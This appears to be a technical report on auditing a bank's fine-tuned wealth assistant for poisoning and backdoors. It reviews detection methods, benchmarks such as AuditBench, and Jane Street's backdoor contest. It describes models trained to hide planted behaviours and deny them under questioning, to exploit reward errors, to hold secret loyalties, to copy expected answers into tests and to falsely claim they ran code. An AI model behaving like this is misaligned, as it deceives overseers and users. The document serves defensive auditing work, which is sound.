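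None of the eight malicious models promoted a product. The agent is instructed to check whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it gives harmful answers to harmless ones. An agent that noticed the wealth assistant's preference for one fund family would have little reason to give the assistant a 9. A bank would have to add hidden promotion to the instructions, replace the 330 requests with its own forbidden requests, and provide a tool that counts company names. It would then need to measure the detection rate again, because the published rate would no longer apply.

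### Reading the fine-tuning data

If the bank can get the wealth assistant's 40,000 training dialogues, an agent should do more than browse them. Opening 24 at random gives it only a 3% chance of seeing one of the 50 that promote the fund family. Summarizing the dialogues in batches of 100 would cover all of them, but the 50 would be spread over about 47 of the 400 batches, usually one to a batch, where a single fund recommendation looks normal.

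Counting mentions works better. If the contractor wrote 400 of the dialogues about retirement, and honest dialogues name the fund family 5% of the time, about 20 should name it. With 50 poisoned dialogues among the 400, about 68 would. An agent with Python can make this count for every company, topic and contractor. It can then read the 68 dialogues to look for repeated phrases or missing charges, which the count would not show.

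The count only works if the poisoned dialogues name the company they promote, and they may not. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned data that made models favour a chosen country, person or religion. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data stopped it, and they recommend auditing the trained model too.

A model can learn a backdoor from data that contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a paper that calls this an inductive backdoor. The model generalises from examples that each look harmless and combines them with what it learned in pretraining. Removing suspicious examples may therefore not prevent the backdoor, because a reviewer could read every example and find none suspicious. The same research found that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's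 behaviour on unrelated subjects, so strange behaviour isn't always deliberate.

A search that finds 50 suspicious dialogues is strong evidence of a problem. If it finds none, the bank still has to test the model, because the search rules out only the cruder kinds of poisoning.

### When the supplier withholds the data

The wealth assistant's supplier might refuse to share the dialogues, perhaps because its agreement with the contractor forbids it. The agent would then lose its best source of ideas for questions. In the study by Egler and colleagues, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent caught malicious models in 1.4% of their audits when it could only question the two models, and in 19.4% when it could only run the standard requests.

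These figures may be too pessimistic for the wealth assistant. Several of the malicious models misbehaved only when a prompt used a code or phrase that the agent could learn from the data. The wealth assistant's trigger is retirement, which an agent would probably ask about anyway. The published results also don't include an agent that had every tool except the data.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, designed an audit for this situation. It is a fixed procedure, not an agent, and it needs only the outputs of the suspect and base models. It first finds the kinds of task on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in response to each of 4,229 prompts, which cover 141 tasks. Both models then read the same text, and at each token the tool measures how far apart their predictions are:

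D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, m is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the models' probabilities are identical, D is 0. If one model assigns 80% to a fund family and 20% to its only rival, and the other does the reverse, D is 0.28 bits.

The tool keeps the three tasks with the highest average D. It collects full answers to those tasks from both models and looks for words or phrases that recur in the suspect model's answers but never appear in the base model's. It flags the model if one of them appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers to a task. The researchers tested this on 216 models trained on 10 to 50 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones. They report few false alarms, and better detection when the poisoning had a stronger effect on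 the model.

The 216 models had learned to insert a particular animal, place, name, year or sentence, which is close to hidden promotion. But a bank couldn't use the tool unchanged. If the base model names the fund family in 5% of its answers, there is a 95% chance that the name appears at least once in 60 answers, and the tool would then discard it. The bank would have to compare how often each model uses the name, as in a paired test. It would also have to add retirement advice to the tool's list of tasks, because the tool can't find a task that isn't listed.

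A supplier that won't hand over the dialogues may still agree to run the bank's agent on its own computers. The bank would get the agent's report and counts of company names, but not the dialogues.

### Training a small part of the model

If a model already has a behaviour but shows it only under a trigger, a little training should be enough to make it show the behaviour everywhere. A model without the behaviour should need more. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test:

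1. The tester writes 200 to 450 examples in which an assistant openly shows the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. The tester copies the suspect model and picks a random fraction of its trainable weights, such as 5%. Training can change only those weights.
3. The copy trains on the examples for about 100 steps. At regular intervals it answers a separate set of questions, and another language model grades how strongly each answer shows the behaviour.
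4. The tester repeats this with other fractions, up to 100%.
5. The tester does the same with a control, which can be a model believed to be clean or a set of examples showing some unrelated behaviour.

The result is a ratio:

R = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

If a copy scores 40 when 5% of its weights are trained and 80 when all of them are, R, the ratio of the two scores, is 0.5. A high R at a small fraction, when the control's R is low, suggests that the behaviour was present before this training. The fraction matters because training too few weights produces the behaviour in neither model, while training all of them produces it in both.

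The researchers first tried the test on five models that misbehaved only when their standing instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. In that situation, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers, much like a wealth assistant that drops its risk warnings once deployed. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish the five models from clean controls. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights, all five bad models learned their hidden behaviour faster than their controls did.

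They then dropped the controls and trained each bad model on all five behaviours. Four of the five learned their own behaviour best. The exception was a model that left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five models learned well.

Next they used AuditBench, other researchers' collection of models with planted behaviours. The test distinguished seven of these models from their base model, including one that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. Those for the sceptical model contained arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly and dismissals of safety reviews.

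Six other AuditBench models were left out of the test because they didn't show their planted behaviour clearly enough, even on prompts meant to bring it out. One of them subtly promotes itself, and another subtly favours Russian interests. These two are the closest in the collection to hidden promotion and propaganda, so the test has no results for the cases a bank would care about most.

The test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for two other behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model.

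Kane and colleagues don't report how often the test misses a bad model or flags a clean one, and they didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The test also doesn't reveal the trigger.

Choosing the control would be the hard part of testing the wealth assistant. Any assistant trained on pension dialogues would probably learn to recommend a pension fund faster than its base model would. The bank should therefore use another supplier's assistant as the control, and repeat the test with examples that promote rival fund families. If the suspect model learns to promote one family using 5% of its weights but needs 25% for the others, and the control shows no such gap, the bank has reason to investigate that family. But the bank would need to suspect the family first to write the examples.

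### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched fine-tuning to find the subjects on which a model behaves unusually. Auditors can use it without first suspecting a particular behaviour. The method trains a clean model, called the anchor, and leaves the suspect model unchanged. For the wealth assistant, the anchor would be the base model.

1. The tester runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activations at the last token of each prompt.
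2. The anchor trains on the same prompts until its activations are as close as possible to the recorded ones.
3. Both models read a new set of prompts, sorted into groups by subject, and the tester measures how much their activations still differ.
4. The tester ranks the groups and reads the ones at the top.

For a prompt x, training reduces the squared distance between the two models' activations h, added up over the layers:

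loss = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

The score in the third step compares their directions:

score = Σ (1 − cos(h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x)))

Comparing activations directly shows everything that fine-tuning changed, most of it harmless. Here the anchor first learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, which shrinks the harmless differences. The 10,000 prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor doesn't learn how the suspect model responds to it. Large differences should therefore remain on prompts that contain the trigger or concern related subjects.

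The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For their Voldemort-quoting model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though only obsessive messages triggered the backdoor. Another model expressed a left-wing slant only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition stood out separately.

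The method's rankings were better than chance for all eight models with backdoors. It was much weaker on political censorship in released Chinese models. Sensitive questions about China stood out on Qwen2.5, but on a DeepSeek model they weren't among the top ten groups. The method also depends on an anchor closely related to the model being examined. When the researchers used a Llama model to examine two Qwen models, few or none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. They don't expect the method to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since no ordinary subject is related to such a string.

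They mainly compared their rankings with random ones, not with the results of other detection methods. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar groups. Twenty-six of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% for any model, even a clean one, so a high rank is only a reason to look further.

The wealth assistant would be a difficult case. If the 10,000 prompts include many retirement questions, the anchor will learn to imitate the promotion, and the difference will disappear. If they include none, retirement will stand out even if the supplier is honest, because legitimate fine-tuning also changed how the assistant handles it. The bank could try leaving out retirement in one run and mortgages in another, to see whether retirement stands out more, but the researchers didn't test this. Behaviour that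 is always on, such as promising guaranteed returns to anyone who asks, is also outside the method's scope, because the anchor would learn to imitate it.

### Cost, access and kind of evidence

| Method | Access | What the tester must supply | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | Answers from both models, and preferably the training data | A description of what counts as harmful | About $1 per audit with data and questions | A report with prompts and answers |
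| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Weights | Examples of the suspected behaviour, and a control | About 14 GPU-hours for one behaviour | A difference in how easily two models learn |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights of the suspect model and a clean relative | Two sets of ordinary prompts | One short fine-tune per suspect model | A ranked list of subjects |

A GPU-hour is one hour on a specialised AI chip. The figure of 14 GPU-hours is based on two models with 8 billion parameters each, eight fractions, three repeats and the average running time that Kane and colleagues report. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $42. All three methods are cheap for a bank, and the bigger expense is paying staff who can run them and interpret the results.

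An agent can produce a prompt that makes the suspect model misbehave but not the base model. This is the most direct evidence, and anyone with both models can check it. Limited-parameter fine-tuning gives indirect evidence, because the bad answers come from a copy that the tester trained on bad examples. It would be wrong to quote them as answers from the supplier's model. The evidence is the difference between the copy's answers and the control's. Activation matching only suggests where to look for bad answers.

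The bank can use activation matching to pick subjects, then question the model about them with an agent or a paired test. Limited-parameter fine-tuning is more useful when the bank suspects a particular behaviour but can't find the prompt that triggers it.

### What a validation report should record

Agents make findings harder to repeat. The same agent can give the same model different scores on different days, and the company that runs the agent's model may change or withdraw it. A validation report needs enough detail for another team to check the result without that agent. It should include:

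- the checksum of the suspect model, the exact version of the base model, and the standing instructions and settings for both
- the agent's model and version, its instructions and tools, and the full record of its prompts and the replies
- the score from every audit, including those that found nothing
- for limited-parameter fine-tuning, the training examples, the fractions, the random seeds, the grader's instructions and the results for the controls
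- for activation matching, the anchor, both sets of prompts and the complete ranking.

The team should then turn whatever the agent found into a fixed test. A note that "the assistant seems to favour one fund family" gives the next reviewer little to work with. The team should instead attach 100 retirement questions and report that the assistant named the family in all 100 answers and the base model named it in five. These should be new questions rather than the ones that worked for the agent. The supplier can run the same questions on its own copy, and the bank can rerun them after each update.

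## Trying the tools on known-bad models

To judge a detection rate, the bank needs to know which models were tested. Researchers measure these rates by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether a tool or team finds it. The bank can test a scanner the same way before relying on it to approve the wealth assistant.

### How to build a fair test

1. Plant a behaviour in a copy of a base model, for example by adding 50 dialogues that favour an invented fund family to a large set of honest ones.
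2. Confirm that the model shows the behaviour when it should, and much less often otherwise.
3. Confirm that the model is otherwise as accurate and fluent as an honest one.
4. Train clean controls by the same method on similar data, without the planted behaviour.
5. Give every model a neutral name, and keep the answers from the testers until they have submitted all their verdicts.
6. Count the bad models they passed (misses) and the clean models they flagged (false alarms).

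Attempts to plant a flaw in a model sometimes fail. The model is then effectively clean, so a tool that passes it is right, even though the result is scored as a miss. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) contains models left over from a series of backdoor tests. Some were spares, but others were left out because they weren't accurate enough or didn't respond reliably enough to their triggers.

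The third step matters because planting a backdoor carelessly can also change a model in unrelated ways. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with clean fine-tunes on four standard benchmarks. Scores on three of them hardly moved, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by −7.5 to +10 points. A scanner that picks up only this kind of change could be mistaken for one that detects backdoors.

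The choice of controls affects how hard a test is. If the only clean model is the base model, a tool can score perfectly by flagging every fine-tuned model. Petrowitsch and colleagues used much stricter controls, whose training data also contained the trigger. A tool that flags one of these controls has detected an unusual phrase in the training data rather than a backdoor.

Hiding the answers means testers can't keep searching until they find what they already know is there. They should also set the threshold for flagging a model in advance, since almost any tool looks good if its owner can choose the threshold after seeing the results.

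### How much a small test can prove

Suppose a scanner raises no false alarms on 20 clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of that result is (1 − f)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

A scanner that wrongly flags one honest model in eight would still get through the test without a false alarm about 7% of the time.

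The same formula applies to misses. If the scanner catches all 20 of 20 bad models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86.1%.

| Models tested, with no errors | False-alarm rate could be as high as | Detection rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

A single error loosens the limits considerably. One false alarm in 20 looks like a rate of 5%, but the upper limit is 21.6%.

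These figures hold only if the models are independent examples of the kind of model the bank will scan. Twenty models fine-tuned on one dataset with different random seeds are closer to one example than to 20. The same weakness affects the 100 audits that Egler and colleagues ran on five harmless models, and Microsoft's 41 models with a single trigger.

### How AuditBench planted and hid its behaviours

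Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to find out which tools help an auditing agent. They trained LoRA adapters on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to give each model one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. Each model's system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4, a fictional product, and doesn't mention the hidden behaviour.

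The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one version the model trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In the other it trained on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. The model then behaved as the documents said PRISM-4 did.

Many of these models revealed their behaviour when asked, which made them too easy to audit. The researchers therefore collected these answers, had another model remove the admissions, and trained the models on the edited versions. A stronger version of this training also used the original answers as examples to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of training against disclosure gives 56 models.

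To confirm that the training had worked, the researchers tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. Every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did.

### Which tools helped the agent

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each audit, it chatted with a suspect model, used one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

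| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and lets the suspect model continue raw text. A forced opening sets the first words of its answer. The agent could also make the model write the user's next message. The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time for these tools, which seems to be why they worked. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available.

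Making the model write the user's side of the conversation was especially good at exposing the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, because the training examples had featured such people. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 audits of another. A bank could try this on the wealth assistant to see what kinds of customers it writes. The bank would need a service that lets it control the format of the conversation, which it can't do in an ordinary chat window.

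Several tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One model wrote programs that passed tests by copying in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that CANARY uses to describe activations, found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. In another case, Petri's reports described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Steering models towards honesty was counterproductive because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

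How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against disclosure, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On the conversation-trained models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The difference may be partly because the researchers adjusted the tools on 12 models that all had the milder training. The published results appear to include those 12 models.

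These success rates show which tools help an agent name a behaviour in a model already known to have one. A bank can't treat them as detection rates, because all 56 models are bad and AuditBench therefore gives no false-alarm rate. An agent asked for ten guesses would also give ten for a clean model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a fault in an early version of their models. In the data for the stronger training, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The affected models learned to finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the audits the researchers scanned, almost always with models that had the stronger training. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they hadn't noticed the fault, a scanner could have used it to tell many of these models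 from clean ones without detecting any planted behaviour.

### Blind tests before AuditBench

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a similar exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025 with people in place of agents. One team taught a Claude model that the program scoring answers during training made 52 errors, all fictional, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. The model learned to exploit these errors, including some it had never practised exploiting, and to hide its reasons.

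Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, including one where a single researcher worked for 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model may not have a small set of documents that explains everything. The wealth assistant would probably be harder to diagnose from its training data, since its promotional dialogues look like ordinary advice.

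TrojAI, the US government programme that tested BAIT, used separate teams to build detectors and to test them. According to IARPA, the intelligence research agency that ran it, developers submitted detectors in a series of rounds, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard. After each round, a test team analysed the conditions under which the detectors worked. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists testers from NIST, Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories. A bank that buys a scanner should look for the same separation between developers and testers. However, developers who repeatedly see their scores on a leaderboard can end up fitting their tools to one set of test models.

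Resilience Media (2026) describes two main approaches from the programme. Some detectors looked for statistical anomalies in the weights, which is fast because it doesn't require running the model on many inputs. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger. Weight analysis became less effective as models grew larger and more complex, so a good result on a small model may not hold for the wealth assistant.

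### Jane Street's contest

In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, invited the public to find backdoors in three language models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two of the entrants, reports that each model was a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service that returned answers and activations. Entrants also had a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters, made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

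Another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises the results that the firm published afterwards:

| Model | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 people |
| Model 1 | A grid of dots and letter Os | Treats the grid as a board in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and works out its next state | Three people, in full |
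| Models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody, in full |

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 100 people entered the challenge. The warm-up backdoor was easier to find than Jane Street had intended, because mentioning pi was often enough to trigger it.

The pair behind *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* got to it by exaggerating what fine-tuning had changed. They took the difference between the two sets of weights and multiplied it by a number α:

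W_α = W_base + α · (W_suspect − W_base)

With α = 1 this is the suspect model itself. At a higher value, the warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio even when the prompt was empty, but at α = 10 it produced mostly gibberish. The pair then used greedy coordinate gradient to search for words that led to the golden ratio, and found strings containing "pi" and "digit". Hughes and colleagues never recovered a planted trigger with that method. It probably worked here because the pair knew the exact output they wanted, and few other prompts would make a model recite the golden ratio.

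The same approach failed on the large models. Exaggerating all the changes produced encyclopaedia-like text in several languages and no sign of the Game of Life. When the pair exaggerated only some of the changes, model 3 started to repeat the token "REF". They settled on "ODE" for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2, then found strings that set off these repetitions.

The pair ran sensible controls, but their answer for model 1 was still wrong. They searched for a string that would make model 1 repeat model 2's word, which didn't work nearly as well, and they found no reliable trigger for any of the three words in the original DeepSeek-V3. These controls indicated that the repetition was specific to each fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning can leave accidental quirks as well as planted ones. To tell these apart, they would have needed a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which they didn't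 have.

### A public claim to have solved all three

On 23 March Kruger announced on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that he had solved the warm-up and all three large models. He reported these triggers:

- "Current date: October 2025" for model 1
- "You are Edward Earth." for model 2
- "You are The Dormant One." for model 3 and the warm-up.

The evidence looked strong. Each large model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times but agreed when its supposed trigger was present. For model 1, Kruger had tried other months of 2025 and October in other years, and none worked. He had logged more than 5,000 test prompts, analysed the weights on rented computers, and had five language models debate the findings. A reader replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

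Jane Street announced the results on 12 May, and Kruger posted a correction saying he had been wrong about every model. He now thinks the large models were only playing the roles he gave them, as heavily trained chat models tend to do.

The planted reply in a well-known research paper on backdoors was "I hate you", and Kruger had assumed it was the signal the organisers wanted people to find. The same expectation affected how he read the weights. His analysis of model 1 had turned up many dots and letter Os, the characters that made up the real trigger, but he discarded them as noise and kept "October", which fitted his theory about dates.

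Kruger now says that exaggerating the weight changes would have clearly revealed the Game of Life. That is doubtful, because the other pair tried it and saw only the text in several languages.

The number of prompts made a false lead likely. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 produces a striking change by chance, 5,000 prompts will produce about five such changes. A tester who examines only those five has a good chance of finding an interesting explanation for at least one.

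*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* shows how a few more controls can cast doubt on such a story. When asked to write a program that checks a user's password, model 1 normally wrote code that scrambled the password before comparing it. With "Current year: 2025." in the standing instructions, it wrote code that compared the plain password, which is less secure. This closely resembles the insecure-code backdoors that researchers often plant. But "Hello." and a time of day had the same effect, while the year 2026 did not. Similarly, a format that made model 2 reply as if it were a software tool did the same to model 1.

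Jane Street's update lists other behaviour that entrants had mistaken for the backdoors. Many people found that "hello claude" made the models claim to be Claude, which DeepSeek models are known to do. Others got strange answers from jailbreak prompts, or German text from model 3.

Before a bank calls an odd answer a backdoor, it should at least repeat the prompt with small changes, try it on the base model, and try it on an honest fine-tune made in a similar way. Kruger did a version of the first check by varying the months and years, and the controls with the original DeepSeek-V3 were a version of the second. Neither was enough without a comparison to an honest fine-tune.

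A bank can't ignore accidental quirks the way a contest judge can. If the wealth assistant gives worse advice whenever a customer starts with "Hello.", that is a defect even if nobody planted it.

### Whether the results carry over to finance

None of these tests involved a hidden preference for a financial product. The AuditBench agent reliably found the self-promoting model through ordinary chat, which is somewhat encouraging, but an assistant that keeps praising PRISM-4 in unrelated conversations is easy to notice. A bias toward particular funds would probably be harder to notice in a wealth assistant, because it is supposed to recommend funds.

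Many of the behaviours were also planted crudely. Half of the conversations used for AuditBench showed the planted behaviour, compared with 50 of the 40,000 dialogues in the invented case. *Competition Report* (2024) describes an earlier contest in which the backdoor was a string that made a model comply with any harmful request. Most entrants missed Jane Street's two disclosed backdoors, even though the output they produced was plainly unlike normal conversation.

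Some newer models come closer to hidden promotion. *narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes versions of Qwen-2.5, in three sizes, that encourage users to take extreme actions if those actions would help one particular politician. They do this when the user already leans in that direction, with no fixed phrase needed as a trigger. As the title indicates, tests that saw only the answers could miss it. A model that did the same for a fund family, when a customer was already thinking of moving a pension, would be much like the wealth assistant.

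The existing tests therefore probably overstate how often the tools would detect a problem in the wealth assistant. They may also understate how often the tools would raise false alarms, because most of the clean models tested were general rather than financial. A tool's failure in these tests is a better guide to how it would perform on the wealth assistant than a success is. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence which fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones too.

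The contest is an exception, because its entrants had a harder task than the bank in one respect. A validator at the bank can list likely harms in advance, but the entrants had no idea what the planted behaviour would look like, and nothing about a DeepSeek model suggests the Game of Life. The contest's failures are therefore a better guide to the bank's chances of detecting behaviour triggered by a secret phrase than to its chances of detecting promotion in answers to retirement questions.

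### A test set for the wealth assistant

The bank could remove much of this uncertainty by building its own set of test models. It would train each one from the assistant's base model, using LoRA on tens of thousands of financial dialogues, as the supplier did. The percentages in the table are the shares of a model's answers that show the behaviour.

| Group | Models | What the bank confirms before the test |
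|---|---|---|
| Strong promotion | 20 | Names one fund family in at least 80% of retirement answers |
| Moderate promotion | 20 | Names it in about 30% |
| Slight promotion | 20 | Names it in about 10% |
| Promotion behind a secret phrase | 20 | At least 80% with the phrase, about 5% without |
| Promotion by omission | 20 | Leaves out the family's charges in at least half of the answers that recommend it |
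| Weakened guardrail | 20 | Promises returns in at least half of the answers to customers who ask |
| Honest fine-tunes | 60 | Names no family unusually often |
| Honest fine-tunes that have seen the phrase | 20 | The phrase changes nothing |
| Approved preference | 20 | Recommends the bank's own funds and says whose they are |

The bank can't set the strength of the promotion directly, so it would have to train models with, say, 20, 50, 100 and 200 promotional dialogues, measure how strongly each one promotes, and group them by the result. To tell slight promotion from a normal rate of 5%, it needs about 430 retirement answers from each model and the same number from a reference, as the paired test showed.

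The favoured family should vary from model to model, because otherwise a tool could pass the test by recognising one name. Some families should be invented and others real. An invented name is easier to detect by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, because it never appears in honest training data.

The 60 honest fine-tunes are the most important part of the set and probably the hardest to produce. Their training data needs to come from many sources, such as the bank's own customer service records, public financial questions and dialogues written by several contractors. If a scanner flags none of the 60, its false-alarm rate for similar models is below about 4.9% with 95% confidence. If all 60 were trained on versions of one dataset, that limit would apply only to models trained on that dataset.

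Some honest fine-tunes will lose guardrails by accident, and how to count a flag on one of these models depends on what the tool is meant to detect. The flag is correct if the tool is meant to detect missing guardrails, but it is a false alarm if the tool is meant to detect deliberate poisoning. The models with an approved preference raise a similar problem, since a paired test should detect the preference, and a reviewer should then check it against the bank's list.

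The bank should keep the results for each group separate, because a combined rate can hide a failure in one group. A scanner that catches every case of strong promotion but no case of slight promotion has a combined detection rate of 50% on those two groups. Twenty models per group allow only a rough estimate of each rate. If the scanner catches 12 of the 20 models with slight promotion, its true detection rate for that group could be between about 36% and 81%.

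The bank also needs separate models for choosing thresholds. If it uses half of the honest fine-tunes for that, only 30 remain for the final test, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate for a scanner with no false alarms rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. Training more honest fine-tunes would be better. If one fine-tune takes five GPU-hours at $3 an hour, all 220 models cost about $3,300, so staff time to write the dialogues and check the models will be the larger expense.

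The staff who build the set shouldn't run the scanner, and a vendor shouldn't see the models before the test. Once a vendor has adjusted its product to these 220 models, the bank needs new models to test the next version.

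## What a scan result means for one model

A detection rate describes how a scanner performs over many models, but the bank has to decide about one. If a scanner flags the wealth assistant, the chance that the assistant is poisoned depends on how often the scanner makes mistakes and how common poisoned models are.

### From error rates to a probability

If 10 of 10,000 models are poisoned, a scanner that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones will flag 9 poisoned models and about 200 clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged models are poisoned. The scanner is right about 98% of all the models, but most of its flags are false because clean models are so much more common.

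Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any share of poisoned models. If p is that share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(poisoned after a flag) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

P(poisoned after a pass) = p·(1 − d) / (p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

| Share poisoned before the scan | Chance after a flag | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 18% | 0.05% |
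| 1 in 50 | 48% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 70% | 0.5% |

A flag from this scanner raises the odds of poisoning by a factor of 45 (d/f), and a pass lowers them by a factor of about 10.

The detection rate in the formula has to be the rate for the behaviour the bank is worried about. Suppose the scanner catches 90% of models with a fixed planted reply but only 30% of those with slight promotion. If 1 model in 20 has slight promotion, a pass lowers the chance that the model has it from 5% to only 3.6%.

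The false-alarm rate has to fit the supplier's way of training too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a detector whose published false-alarm rate came entirely from models trained with one recipe. Two of six clean models in a later run, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that run. A bank seldom knows whether its supplier's recipe resembles the one in the test. If the true false-alarm rate for that recipe is 10%, a flag multiplies the odds by 9 instead of 45, and the 70% in the table becomes 32%. (Small tests also leave both rates uncertain.)

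A 4% chance of poisoning can justify rejecting a model. If replacing the assistant would cost $200,000 and using a poisoned one would cost $10 million in compensation and fines, the expected loss at 4% is $400,000, twice the cost of replacement. More testing will usually cost less than replacing the assistant or accepting the expected loss, so the bank should treat a flag from the scan as a reason to test further.

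### The supplier's record

Nobody knows the true share of poisoned models, so the figures in the first column of the table are assumptions. The bank can try several. If it would make the same decision at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 20, it doesn't need a better estimate.

The bank can narrow the range using what it knows about the supplier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists factors that affect how far to trust a model, including confidence in its developer and release process, access to records of its training, and independent audits. It also warns that open weights make independent analysis easier but do not guarantee that the training was benign.

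Suppose the bank starts with an estimate of 1 in 200 that a supplier's model is poisoned. One supplier hands over every dialogue, names its contractors and has had an outside audit. The validators judge that a supplier with clean data is five times as likely to have such a record as one with poisoned data, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. Another supplier can't say who wrote its pension dialogues. The validators judge this four times as likely if the data is poisoned, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 50. If the scan then flags both models, the chance of poisoning is 4% for the first supplier's model and 48% for the second's.

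The factors of five and four are judgements, and nobody has measured them. The validators should write them down before they run the scan, because they may be tempted to rate the supplier as more trustworthy once its model has been flagged and a launch date is near.

### Why a second tool may add little

If two tools with the same error rates both flag a model, and their mistakes are unrelated, each flag multiplies the odds of poisoning by 45. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is poisoned then rises to 67%. This assumes that a clean model wrongly flagged by one tool is no more likely than any other clean model to be wrongly flagged by the other.

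Tools that look for the same sign break this assumption. An honest supplier's unusual learning rate, for example, could cause false flags from every tool that measures weight changes. Suppose the second tool flags 80% of the clean models that the first one wrongly flagged, and 95% of the poisoned models that the first one caught. Its flag then multiplies the odds of poisoning by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, raising the chance from 4.3% to 5.1%. Passes have the same problem. Two tools that each miss 10% of bad models will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but nearly 10% if they miss almost all the same models.

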